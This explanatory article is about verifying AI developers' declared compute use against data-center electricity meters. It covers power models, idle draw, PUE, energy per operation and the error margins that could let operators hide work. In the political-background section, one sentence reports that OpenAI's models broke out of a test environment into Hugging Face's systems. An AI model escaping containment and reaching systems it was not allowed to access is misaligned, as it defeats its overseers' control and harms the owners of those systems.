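# Checking declared AI compute use against data-center electricity consumption

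## What is being compared when AI compute is checked against electricity?

Checking AI compute against electricity is a proposed way to verify what an AI developer says about its use of computing power. The company or state that runs a data center (the operator) declares how much computing it did in a given period and for what purposes. An outside party (the verifier) works out how much electricity the declared computing should have used and compares this with what the meters recorded. If the meters recorded more than expected, the operator may have left some work out of its declaration; if they recorded less, it may have declared work it never did. Most research on the method concerns international agreements on AI, though a national regulator could also use it on a single company.

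Suppose a data center has 10,000 AI accelerators, the specialized chips, mostly GPUs, on which developers train and run their models. A chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour, whatever it computes, so the operator has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. The operator declares that 6 million were busy and 1.2 million were idle. Of the busy chip-hours, 4.2 million went to customer serving, which means running trained models to answer requests from outside users. The other 1.8 million went to research inference, which means running trained models for the developer's own research, for example as coding or experiment agents.

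A real declaration would be longer. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every workload with its GPU-hours, chip type, time window and user. The company would then convert the different chips into a common unit, such as "H100-equivalents" (the H100 is an Nvidia accelerator), and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In their invented example, 19% of compute goes to serving customers, 64% goes to research and development that makes models more capable, and 7% is idle.

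### Units of computing and of electricity

Chip-hours measure time, and a chip can do a lot or a little in an hour. The usual unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation; where integer arithmetic is included, the literature speaks simply of operations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the standard conversion:

Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

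If a chip's peak is 10^15 FLOP per second, a round figure chosen for convenience, the same 6 million busy chip-hours in the example come to about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization and about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 10%.

Utilization has two meanings. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak rate that goes to operations the model strictly requires. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chip executes, including repeated ones. The two differ mainly in training, where recomputing an intermediate result is often quicker than fetching it from memory. In inference they are equal by default, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written largely at the research institute RAND. The paper puts utilization anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and implementation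 quality, and says an MFU of about 50% is common in training.

Electricity use can be measured as power, the rate of use in watts, or as energy, the total used over time in kilowatt-hours. A chip that draws 1,000 watts for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour. The distinction matters because a monthly bill gives only energy, while a meter that takes readings many times a second gives a power trace, a record of how the draw rose and fell.

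Servers, storage and network equipment together make up a data center's IT load. The facility also uses energy for cooling and loses some in its electrical systems. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses, so it cannot fall below 1. In 2023, US facilities specialized in AI had an average PUE of 1.14, compared with 1.43 for all US data centers, according to a government-commissioned report cited by Epoch AI, a research institute. This means that for every 100 kilowatt-hours used by IT equipment, the average AI facility used another 14 on everything else, and the average US data center used another 43. A verifier who meters the whole building and assumes the wrong PUE will misjudge how much computing takes place inside.

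The last item is idle draw, the power a chip or server uses while switched on but doing no declared work. How much electricity the example's 1.2 million idle chip-hours use depends on what "idle" means. Dean and Larsen's idle category includes both chips that nobody has turned on and chips that are not in use, such as spares kept ready to replace failed ones. An unplugged rack uses no electricity, but a spare kept running draws idle power for the whole month. On a meter, the electricity used by a group of running spares could look the same as that used by a smaller number of busy chips.

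### Four claims in one declaration

The operator in the example has declared four things: how many chips were busy, how many operations they did, what kind of work it was, and who it was for. Electricity use is much better evidence for some of these claims than for others.

Electricity data is best for checking how many chips were busy. Baker and colleagues describe chip-hours as a coarse measure with several physical correlates, and suggest counting them with electricity meters on the units that distribute power to each server. The industry also bills customers by the chip-hour, so operators already keep records that can be compared with the meter readings.

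The number of operations is harder to estimate from electricity use. To convert kilowatt-hours to operations, a verifier needs to know the energy per arithmetic operation, which varies with the chip, the type of arithmetic, the traffic between chip and memory, the clock speed and the temperature. Baker and colleagues say a core problem is that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even from physical measurements.

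A monthly total gives almost no information about the kind of work. A power trace may give more, if power use rises and falls in different patterns during training and inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) frames this as a statistical test. It models the power behind the meter as a fixed overhead plus the AI workload's draw, and its null hypothesis is that the facility runs only its declared workload. However, training and inference overlap. Dean and Larsen count reinforcement learning "rollouts", the trial answers that a model produces during its own training, as internal inference, so some of what an operator declares as inference is also part of making a new model.

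The same model on the same chips can answer a paying customer or an in-house research agent, so whom the chips worked for is not a physical property of the computation. Any difference between the two in the power record has to come from circumstances such as when requests arrive or how the operator groups them. Many current proposals nevertheless depend on a company's claim about whom its chips worked for, because they aim to limit the company's own research without restricting its customers.

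All four claims concern a data center that the verifier already knows about. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses are accurate, that they comply with the rules, that known data centers have no undeclared uses, and that no undeclared data centers exist. Electricity metering serves mainly to rule out undeclared uses of known data centers. Even if declared compute and metered electricity matched perfectly at the 10,000-chip site, the operator could still have another data center elsewhere.

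### Why verifiers look to power

All computing uses electricity, whether or not the operator has declared it. Cryptographic methods do not capture all computing in this way. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) reviews two of them: zero-knowledge proofs of inference, which are meant to show that a computation ran as stated without revealing its contents, and proof-of-useful-work schemes. An operator can pass the proofs with little computation, without doing the work they are supposed to attest. The useful-work schemes establish a minimum amount of declared work but not the upper limit on other computing that a verifier needs to detect undeclared use.

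The other advantage is that the verifier can measure power without relying on anything the operator controls. Most research on AI power use relies on tools that the operator would control. The tool in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), for instance, uses Nvidia and Intel software libraries that read or estimate power from the hardware, and Nvidia's documentation suggests an error of about ±5% for its library. That is accurate enough for planning a building, but the readings are of little use in a dispute because they pass through machines that the operator runs. The verifier can instead use an off-chip meter, a power or current sensor outside the chip, which the verifier can own and the chip's software cannot alter.

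The alternative is to trust security features inside the chips, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current ones are secure enough. By their rough estimate, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Off-chip sensors can be added to existing data centers. A few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole site, while precise readings for each chip could require thousands of new parts per site, placed between the chips and their power supplies. Metering the whole site is cheaper but less exact, because the verifier must subtract the consumption of everything else in the building.

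Baker and colleagues argue against putting electricity at the center. Electricity has many uses besides AI, so a regime that tried to account for it would need intrusive checks on all of them. They prefer to account for the chips and to use power as evidence about what the chips did.

### From grid intelligence to sensors beside the chip

The early version of the idea did not require a declaration. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers. They listed energy monitoring among the "national technical means", which one state can use on another without its consent. A state could obtain grid data through espionage or use devices that measure activity on the grid. If it knew with reasonable accuracy how much energy reached a site, it could estimate the FLOP and judge whether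 the site exceeded a permitted size. As a precedent, they cited economists who had compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. Wasil and colleagues cautioned that such coarse measurements might catch only large violations and that converting energy into FLOP needed further research.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a check based on the operator's own records. A data center would keep a registry of what its chips did, let the verifier check the entries, and then show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a prohibited training run. Scher and Thiergart thought it "likely difficult" to classify workloads by their power consumption when the opponent is a well-resourced state, though perhaps feasible if the verifier also had temporary access to the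 code.

Baker and colleagues combined the two lines of thought and called the result compute accounting, a term earlier writers had used for estimating how much compute a cloud customer consumed. In their 2025 paper, it means comparing the total compute a site used, as estimated with sensors outside the chips, with the compute that verified declarations explain. The paper outlines three ways to do this, based on chip-hours, operations and the physical signature of each workload. Unlike in Wasil and colleagues' version, the measured party cooperates by submitting a declaration and allowing meters on site, so the verifier can hope for much smaller errors than grid data would allow. The proposal still covers only large deployments, with thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and Baker and colleagues expect smaller ones to fall within the sensors' margin of error. They also say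 that the approach has unsolved technical problems.

The experimental work is very recent. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* derives an upper limit on the hidden computing that a given power trace allows, without considering the type of workload. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements with current-sensing hardware on an Nvidia H200 NVL accelerator. Measuring one accelerator is quite different from metering a data center with an uncooperative operator.

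### The political and legal position in late 2026

The prospect of an agreed slowdown made the question urgent. On July 28, 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatories, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as Nolan (2026) reported for *Fortune* in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Experts told Nolan that no company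 could credibly slow down alone, and that the companies wanted a neutral arrangement for verifying that a slowdown was happening.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats a restriction on inputs, such as a limit on compute or on the use of AI to automate AI research, as the most representative form of slowdown. Such a limit is hard to enforce without knowing where the compute goes. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues with medium confidence that nearly every pacing proposal short of switching off the chips needs audited disclosures, even one that only delays a company's internal use of a new model, because the obvious way around any rule is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. Dean and Larsen, who set out how such disclosures would work, concede that their basic version, which starts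 from the companies' own logs, is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that further measures could hold the error to about 6%. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is more sceptical and expects that checking only aggregates, such as the split between training and inference, will not be sufficient.

US federal law does not yet require any of this, as far as the public record shows. Compute Law Blog (2026) found that, as of May, Congress had enacted none of the bills that would make AI data centers report their electricity use. One of these, the Clean Cloud Act, would require any AI data center drawing more than 100 kilowatts, a threshold that a hundred or so accelerators could reach, to report its total electricity consumption and its supplier. A verifier would then have an electricity figure but no chip-hours to compare it with. Under the export-control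 proposal in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cloud providers would report each customer's FLOP to the Commerce Department twice a year, backed by billing and utilization records but no electricity readings.

The published milestones of the voluntary accord between the White House and six technology companies do not fill either gap. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and that the other commitments concern board committees and internal controls. These American measures do not settle what European Union, state or treaty law may require. Dean and Larsen treat the disclosure as voluntary. They would first put it in the safety frameworks that companies keep under California's SB 53, then move it as soon as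 possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reporting.

The president could veto a federal mandate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs after the November elections. But he notes that Donald Trump opposes both pacing and binding AI rules, and that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

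## How much electricity should a given number of chip-hours use?

To turn a declaration into an expected meter reading, a verifier starts from the power of one accelerator and its share of the server around it, adds the site's other IT equipment, and scales the sum up for cooling and electrical losses:

Site energy = PUE × (busy chip-hours × busy power + idle chip-hours × idle power + other IT energy)

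Busy power and idle power cover the accelerator and its share of the server's processors, memory, network cards and fans. Other IT energy covers storage, network switches and servers without accelerators.

In a slower month, the operator of the same 10,000-accelerator site declares 60% of its 7.2 million chip-hours busy (4.32 million) and the other 2.88 million idle. If, in round numbers, a busy accelerator draws 1.0 kW, an idle one draws 0.25 kW, there is no other IT energy, and the PUE is 1.2, then the busy hours use 4.32 gigawatt-hours (GWh; one is a million kilowatt-hours) and the idle hours use 0.72 GWh. The IT load is therefore 5.04 GWh, and multiplying by 1.2 gives about 6.05 GWh for the site.

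The two power figures are close to what a real server draws. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. It drew 7.92 kW while training a language model and 1.86 kW while idle, or 0.99 kW and 0.23 kW per accelerator. With these values and the US average PUE of 1.14 for AI facilities, the formula gives 5.64 GWh instead of 6.05 GWh. The change in PUE accounts for about three quarters of the difference.

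### Rated power and measured power

A verifier without measurements will be tempted to use the manufacturer's rated power (thermal design power, in the industry's term). For the Brookhaven server that would have been a large mistake. Latif and colleagues took these readings at the rack's power distribution units:

| State of the server | Server power (kW) | Per accelerator (kW) | Share of rating |
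|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 | 0.23 | 18% |
| Training an image classifier, small batches | 4.68 | 0.59 | 46% |
| Training an image classifier, large batches | 6.26 | 0.78 | 61% |
| Training a language model | 7.92 | 0.99 | 78% |
| Stress test of accelerators and processors | 8.43 | 1.05 | 83% |
| Manufacturer's rating | 10.2 | 1.28 | 100% |

Even a program written to push everything in the server to its limit left 17% of the server's rated power unused. This margin probably comes from the fans, memory and processors, which rarely all peak together, rather than from the accelerators. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, H100s running Linpack, a standard linear-algebra test, drew about 695 watts each, almost exactly their 700-watt rating.

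If the verifier used the server's power rating instead of 1.0 kW in the example, the expected total would rise from 6.05 to 7.47 GWh. The operator could then run more than half of its declared idle hours at full power before metered consumption reached that total.

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) measured the error in energy estimates based on power ratings. It combined the Brookhaven data with a cloud company's benchmark results, for a total of nine training runs on the same type of H100 server. Average power per server ranged from 4.6 to 7.79 kW. Estimates based on the server's rating were off by 37% on average, and estimates based on the accelerators' rating alone, which leave out the rest of the server, were off by 27%.

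Their own model has the form

Server power = idle power + b × log(x) / (a + log(x))

where x is the number of FLOP each server performs per training step, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Power climbs from the idle level and flattens out as the work gets heavier. The average error was about 11% on the runs used for fitting and 5.4% on four other runs, which Newkirk and colleagues suspect were easier to predict because they kept the hardware busier. All of these runs were tiny by commercial standards, with at most 64 servers.

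In the same paper, Newkirk and colleagues work through the whole calculation for a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days, which is 43.2 million chip-hours. The cluster uses 49 GWh at a modelled 7.3 kW per server and 68 GWh at the rated 10.2 kW. Losses are easy to count twice, and this calculation does so by applying a PUE of 1.1 and adding a further 10% for power conversion and switching, although the paper defines PUE as including such losses. With the PUE alone, the lower figure would be about 43 GWh.

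### How much busy power varies

In the table above, power draw varies by more than 3 kW across training jobs on one server. Both image-classifier rows are the same model trained on the same data. Training took almost 27 hours and 123 kilowatt-hours with small batches, and a little over 5 hours and 30 kilowatt-hours with large ones. Energy use per chip-hour differed much less, at roughly 0.57 kilowatt-hours with small batches and 0.71 with large ones. This favors declaring chip-hours, since a verifier who knew only that the operator had trained this classifier could misjudge the electricity used by a factor of four.

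Newer accelerators show an even wider range. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) tested Nvidia's B200 and B300, rated at 1,000 and 1,100 watts, at the settings that gave the highest throughput. Both chips drew at least 95% of their rated power on a vision model built from large matrix multiplications. The B300 drew only 36%, or about 400 watts, on a convolutional network, which runs as a long series of small operations. Zand and colleagues infer that the chip was waiting between operations and suspect immature software, though their data do not establish the cause. If they are right, a software update could raise the power drawn during a busy chip-hour without changing what the operator declares. They measured power only for image models, and large language models may well be nearer the top of the range.

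The operator can also control busy power directly, since Nvidia's chips can be set to a power cap. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tested H100s and H200s under caps from 200 to 700 watts. In those tests, the chips drew up to 100 watts more when the numbers fed into a calculation were random than when they were constant.

When chips serve a model, their power draw depends on traffic. *The 1/W Law* (2026) uses a curve from earlier measurements in which an H100 draws about 300 watts when it has hardly any requests and about 600 watts when it has many, passing the halfway point at around 18 simultaneous requests. A serving fleet that runs half-empty at night would therefore have a lower average busy power than the same fleet under steady load.

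A verifier could in principle estimate busy power much more accurately if the operator declared each job's number format and batch size. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) ran almost 3,000 short training jobs on six GPU models to test how well model FLOP utilization predicts a chip's power. Fitting one straight line per GPU model gave an average error of around 10%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the error to around 1%, no more than the variation between repeats of the same job. But the jobs ran on single GPUs, with honest inputs and power readings from the chips' own sensors, and nobody has yet shown 1% error for a whole data center.

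A verifier has to do all of this separately for each type of accelerator. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) uses Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks to calculate a design power of 1,454 watts per accelerator for the GB200 generation and 1,663 watts for the GB300, including the server's share. These are ratings, so actual draw is probably lower. They also leave out the switches that connect the accelerators within the rack, which the paper assumes use 15.3 kW per GB200 rack, or another 210 watts per accelerator. A verifier using such figures must count the switches under other IT energy, or the calculation will omit them.

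### What idle chips draw

Idle power varies, even on a single chip. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports idle readings from 62.9 to 96.2 watts on one A100, Nvidia's data-center chip from 2020. The lowest reading came from a cold card before any program had opened a connection to it. The highest came straight after a heavy calculation, and the draw fell to 76.5 watts within five consecutive readings. Chowdhury, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Calculus*, give 40 to 60 watts for an idle A100, which is below all of those readings, and 300 to 400 watts at full load.

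A chip cools down in seconds or minutes, so the 96-watt reading is a poor guide to a month's energy use. A program that stays loaded has a much larger effect. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power of 756 GPUs in a university cluster every second for 31 days. They distinguish a GPU with nothing loaded, which drops to its baseline power, from one that has a program loaded but shows almost no activity. In one job on an L40S, a mid-range Nvidia data-center GPU, power was about 35 watts at baseline and about 110 watts when a program was loaded but inactive. In a separate test, power was still elevated after 34 minutes of inactivity. Lei and colleagues think this happens because the chips' clocks are kept fast to allow a quick response when work arrives.

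The line between busy and idle therefore depends on how the terms are defined. Among jobs of at least two hours, GPUs were active for 61% of the time the scheduler had assigned them to a job, loaded but inactive for 15%, and had nothing loaded for 24%. An operator whose records follow the scheduler or the customer's bill would declare all of these hours as busy. The three states accounted for 83%, 10% and 7% of the energy, which implies that a loaded but inactive GPU drew about half as much power as an active one, and an unloaded GPU about a fifth as much.

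Serving jobs spent 61% of their running time loaded but inactive. When Lei and colleagues replayed request records from OpenAI, Qwen and Azure services on L40S GPUs, the share ranged from 14% to 76%. In another test, they concentrated the requests on a few GPUs in a pool of eight and slowed the clocks on the others, which cut the pool's energy use by 44%. Average utilization changed little, but the slowest responses took at least 80% longer. Two operators could therefore declare the same chip-hours for the same service and honestly report very different electricity use.

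Over the whole month, the cluster's GPUs used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at their rated power. A university cluster has more debugging and more gaps between jobs than a commercial one, so this percentage will not apply to commercial clusters, but their declarations would still need to define idle. A verifier would want the declaration to divide chip-hours into at least three categories (active, loaded but waiting, and unloaded), each with its own power figure. It would also want a fourth category for chips that are switched off.

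### The rest of the IT load

The example sets other IT energy to zero, but every real site uses some. Lei and colleagues cite earlier estimates that GPUs account for about 60% of the power in a multi-GPU server but only about 41% of the total power in an AI cluster.

Ordinary servers use a good deal of electricity even when idle. *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing* (2026) reports that an Intel server drew 251 watts when idle and 460 at most, while an AMD server drew 204 watts when idle and 310 at most. Suppose the example site also has 1,000 servers like the Intel one for storing and preparing data. They would use 181 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a month if idle and 331 MWh if running at maximum power. The verifier must either meter them separately or accept an uncertainty of 150 MWh.

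### Cooling, season and load

Of all the terms, PUE depends most on location and weather. Many data centers use "free cooling", in which outside air or water carries heat away without chillers. According to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), the PUE of such systems ranges from 1.05 to 1.4 depending on outdoor conditions, while that of purely mechanical cooling varies little between locations. The season matters even at well-designed sites. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) shows hourly simulations of a liquid-cooled AI data center in Virginia and in Texas, in which cooling power is substantially higher in summer. A verifier who applied the annual average PUE to a July electricity bill would mistake some of the extra cooling power for computing.

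The type of cooling also changes the figure. In a simulation by Ko, Sur and colleagues (*Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*, 2026), warm-water liquid cooling reduced a building's annual PUE from 1.43 to 1.25. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026), which covers 19 climate zones, found that liquid cooling used a median of 43% to 45% less cooling energy than air cooling, depending on whether the system evaporated water to shed the heat.

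PUE does not capture every effect of a change in cooling, because air-cooled servers contain their own fans. Newkirk and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 servers have twelve fan modules behind the server's power connection, so a meter there counts fan power as IT load. If liquid cooling replaces the fans, the IT load falls and the PUE can stay the same or rise. In the simulation by Ko and colleagues, total energy fell by 37.9%, far more than the lower PUE can explain. If the energy and PUE figures refer to the same air-cooled baseline, the IT equipment's energy use must have fallen by about 29%. The 0.99 kW figure from Brookhaven is for an air-cooled server, so it may be too high for a liquid-cooled site with the same chips.

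Full-year measurements of PUE are scarce. A good set comes from Frontier, a liquid-cooled supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) analyzes Frontier's 2023 data at ten-minute intervals. The PUE stayed between 1.03 and 1.10 and was close to 1.05 for most of the year. It was highest when the machine was lightly loaded, because pumps and fans use some power regardless of load. The paper's model predicted cooling power from the IT load, water flows and temperatures, and the resulting PUE estimate was within 0.01 of the measured value in 98.7% of test cases. The test cases were random moments from the same year as the training data, so predictions for a new year might be worse.

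The fixed part of the cooling load also makes the formula slightly less accurate. Frontier's IT load ranged from 8 to 29 megawatts, while its cooling and other overhead ranged only from 0.5 to 1.1 megawatts. Multiplying every kilowatt-hour by the average PUE therefore overstates how much the site's total electricity use rises when one more chip starts running.

### What an error is worth in chip-hours

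The verifier ultimately cares about chip-hours, so it helps to express every uncertainty in that unit. Rearranging the formula gives

Busy chip-hours = (site energy / PUE − other IT energy − all chip-hours × idle power) / (busy power − idle power)

In the example, turning one idle chip-hour into a busy one adds 0.75 kilowatt-hours to the IT load and 0.9 to the site total. (If the cooling load did not respond at all, it would add only 0.75 to the site total as well.) Dividing an energy error by 0.9 shows how many such chip-hours would have the same effect on the meter:

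| Error | Energy on the site meter | Equivalent chip-hours | Share of declared busy hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in busy power | 518 MWh | 576,000 | 13% |
| 1,000 ordinary servers at full load, thought idle | 181 MWh | 201,000 | 5% |
| 0.05 kW in idle power | 173 MWh | 192,000 | 4% |
| 0.03 in PUE | 151 MWh | 168,000 | 4% |

The estimate of busy hours is most sensitive to the figure used for busy power. A 10% error in that figure changes the estimate by 13%, because chips also draw power when idle and busy hours can be inferred only from the difference between busy and idle power. If idle power were half of busy power, as on the serving curve in *The 1/W Law*, the same error would change the estimate by 20%.

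A 10% error is realistic. Suppose the chips are loaded but waiting for a fifth of the operator's busy hours, about the proportion Lei and colleagues found among running programs, and a waiting server draws half as much power as an active one. Average busy power is then 10% below that of fully active chips, and a verifier who overlooks this will expect 518 MWh too much. The 1% error that Enskat and Wiesner reached for single GPUs would correspond to only 57,600 chip-hours.

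The 0.03 error in PUE applies to a verifier who knows the site well. If the verifier knows only that the site uses free cooling, PUE could be anywhere from 1.05 to 1.4, and the uncertainty is 1.96 million chip-hours, or 45% of the declared busy hours.

### What a meter on the IT load removes

If the verifier meters the IT load directly, the calculation no longer needs the PUE, which varies with the season, the climate and the efficiency of the chillers. The expected reading in the example is then 5.04 GWh, and the last row of the table no longer applies. Separate meters on the accelerator servers would remove the row for ordinary servers too. Where the meters go is a practical matter for the reconciliation, but electricity used by any fans or power converters downstream of them still counts as IT load.

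Metering the IT load does not reduce the uncertainty in busy power. A 10% error in busy power still produces an error of 576,000 chip-hours, because the smaller energy error is now divided by 0.75 instead of 0.9. For a site that already knows its PUE to within 0.03, moving the meter therefore removes one of the smaller uncertainties but not the largest, which is busy power.

### Claims that a total can refute

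Some declarations fail even if the verifier assumes that cooling uses no electricity. Suppose the operator declares 6 million busy chip-hours, as in the opening example, and says they were all heavy training like the language-model run at Brookhaven. The busy hours alone would need 5.94 GWh. If the site meter shows 5 GWh, the declaration is false, because PUE cannot fall below 1.

Without the statement about the type of work, the verifier could not use the same 5 GWh to reject the declared hours. At the 0.59 kW of the small-batch image classifier, 6 million busy hours and 1.2 million idle ones need only about 3.8 GWh before cooling. To reject a number of busy hours, the verifier also needs a minimum power for those hours, which depends on the declared workload and any power cap. The only minimum that holds for every workload is the idle draw. If all 10,000 accelerators were in switched-on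 servers like Brookhaven's for the whole month, they used at least 1.67 GWh, so a lower total means some were off.

The metered total can also be too high for the declared use. Suppose the operator claims that it paused all work and left the chips idle. With no models loaded, the chips would use 2.16 GWh at a PUE of 1.2. Even if every chip had a model loaded and drew half of its busy power, the total would be 4.32 GWh at the same PUE, or about 5 GWh at a PUE of 1.4. A reading of 6.05 GWh would therefore be too high for the claim to be true.

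The manufacturer's power rating works well as a ceiling on consumption, though it is of little use for predicting it. Ten thousand H100s in servers running at their full rating all month would use 9.18 GWh. If a meter on those servers shows more, the operator has more hardware than it declared. At a PUE of 1.2, the ceiling at the site meter is about 11 GWh, but an operator that exceeds it can still attribute the excess to cooling.

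## Can watts be converted into operations?

A verifier who counted the busy chip-hours perfectly would still not know how many operations the chips had carried out. Nvidia's A100 can perform at most 19.5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit floating-point numbers (fp32) and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers (int8), so an hour at full speed can include 32 times as many operations in int8 as in fp32. Chips also rarely run at full speed. When Enskat and Wiesner trained language models on an A100, the average MFU (the share of the chip's peak speed actually used) was 0.4% when the chip processed one text at a time and 28.1% when it processed 128 together, yet an operator would declare the hours as busy in both cases.

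The gap matters because some rules count operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* gives the example of a US executive order that temporarily made developers report any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Baker and colleagues propose estimating such a figure directly from a power record:

Operations = ∫ P(t) × η(t) dt

Here P(t) is the chips' power at time t, in watts, and η(t) is the number of operations they perform per joule at that time. (A joule is one watt for one second, so a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules.) If η were constant, the verifier could calculate the month's operations by multiplying the month's energy by η.

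A meter measures P(t) but not η(t), which Baker and colleagues would estimate from the chip's temperature, cooling and wear, from reference measurements on similar chips, and perhaps from the chip's magnetic field. They think the error could be small for any given workload. However, the verifier does not know the workload at the start, and the operator's account of it is one of the claims the verifier is checking.

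### The four drivers of energy per operation

Energy per operation is 1/η, and the physics of chips explains why it moves. A chip's circuits store small electric charges, and it takes energy to switch a circuit between 0 and 1. The standard power law for chips adds up all this switching:

P = α × C × V² × f + P₀

C is the capacitance of the circuits, which is the charge they hold per volt. V is the supply voltage, f is the clock speed in ticks per second, and α is the share of the capacitance that switches in an average tick. P₀ is the power that the chip draws whatever it computes. If the chip completes N operations per tick, it performs N × f operations per second. Dividing the switching power by this rate gives

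Energy per operation = α × (C / N) × V²

The clock speed cancels out, so running a chip faster does not in itself increase the energy per operation. But a faster clock normally needs a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* uses this formula to identify four drivers: number format, operand values, the distance data travels, and voltage. A 32-bit multiplier has more circuitry to switch than an 8-bit one, and the chip completes fewer 32-bit operations per tick. Operand values, the numbers that go into the calculation, matter because circuits switch only when bits change, and most don't switch during a long run of zeros. Distance affects C because a number from the main memory passes through more wiring than one from the small, fast cache on the chip.

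All four depend on the operator's choices, and a power meter cannot separate their effects. A chip can draw the same power whether it performs a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little. Estimates for an older generation of chips range from 0.03 to 100 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending on the format and where the data is stored.

P₀ complicates the conversion further, because the meter's reading includes it. Suppose an A100's P₀ is 80 watts, which is within the range of idle readings for that chip. P₀ then adds 0.32 pJ to each operation if the chip performs 250 trillion operations per second, but 32 pJ if it performs only 2.5 trillion.

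### One multiplication, sixty ways

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* measured these effects by running the same calculation on one A100 under 60 combinations of settings. The calculation multiplies two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, which takes 2 × 2,048³, or about 17 billion, operations. This count is the same whatever numbers the matrices contain, so any difference in total energy reflects a difference in energy per operation.

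The 60 combinations came from five formats, six kinds of operand values and two data locations. The formats were fp32, Nvidia's shortened version of it (tf32), two 16-bit formats (fp16 and bf16), and int8. The operand values ranged from all zeros, through random numbers, to patterns in which neighbouring numbers differ in every bit. The data either stayed in the chip's cache or streamed in from main memory. Each reading covered about 1.5 seconds of back-to-back multiplications and came from the chip's own energy counter.

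Format made by far the largest difference. With the other two settings fixed, the most expensive format typically used 13.5 times as much energy per operation as the cheapest. Operand values changed the cost 1.88-fold and data location only 1.04-fold. The table gives the extremes, along with the number of operations that each would yield per kilowatt-hour:

| Setting | Energy per operation (pJ) | Operations per kilowatt-hour |
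|---|---|---|
| fp32, most expensive values | 19.5 | 1.8 × 10^17 |
| fp16, most expensive case | 2.19 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| fp16, cheapest case | 1.10 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| int8, all zeros | 0.786 | 4.6 × 10^18 |

The number of operations per kilowatt-hour rises 25-fold from top to bottom. Multiplying the three factors gives 26.5, so they seem to act almost independently. For training large models, the twofold range within fp16 is probably more relevant than the full range, since according to the paper such training would be highly likely to use a 16-bit format. A twofold range is still wide for a verifier checking whether a developer has crossed a threshold.

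*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* is recent work on a single chip, so it is useful that earlier experiments also found that operand values affect power draw. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews several of these earlier experiments. In one, Bhalachandra and colleagues multiplied large matrices of 64-bit numbers on an A100. Random values drew 67% more power than fixed values and ran about 4% slower, so they used roughly 74% more energy per operation. In another, Gregersen and colleagues changed the distribution and arrangement of the values and found differences in power of almost 40%. Their main tests took the same time to the microsecond, so timing the tests would not have revealed the difference.

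The likely cause is the number of bits that flip. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) reports that a GPU of this type has 3,456 units for 64-bit arithmetic, each with 192 input bits that may flip from one cycle to the next. Some flips also use more energy than others, so even a count of flipped bits would not give the exact energy.

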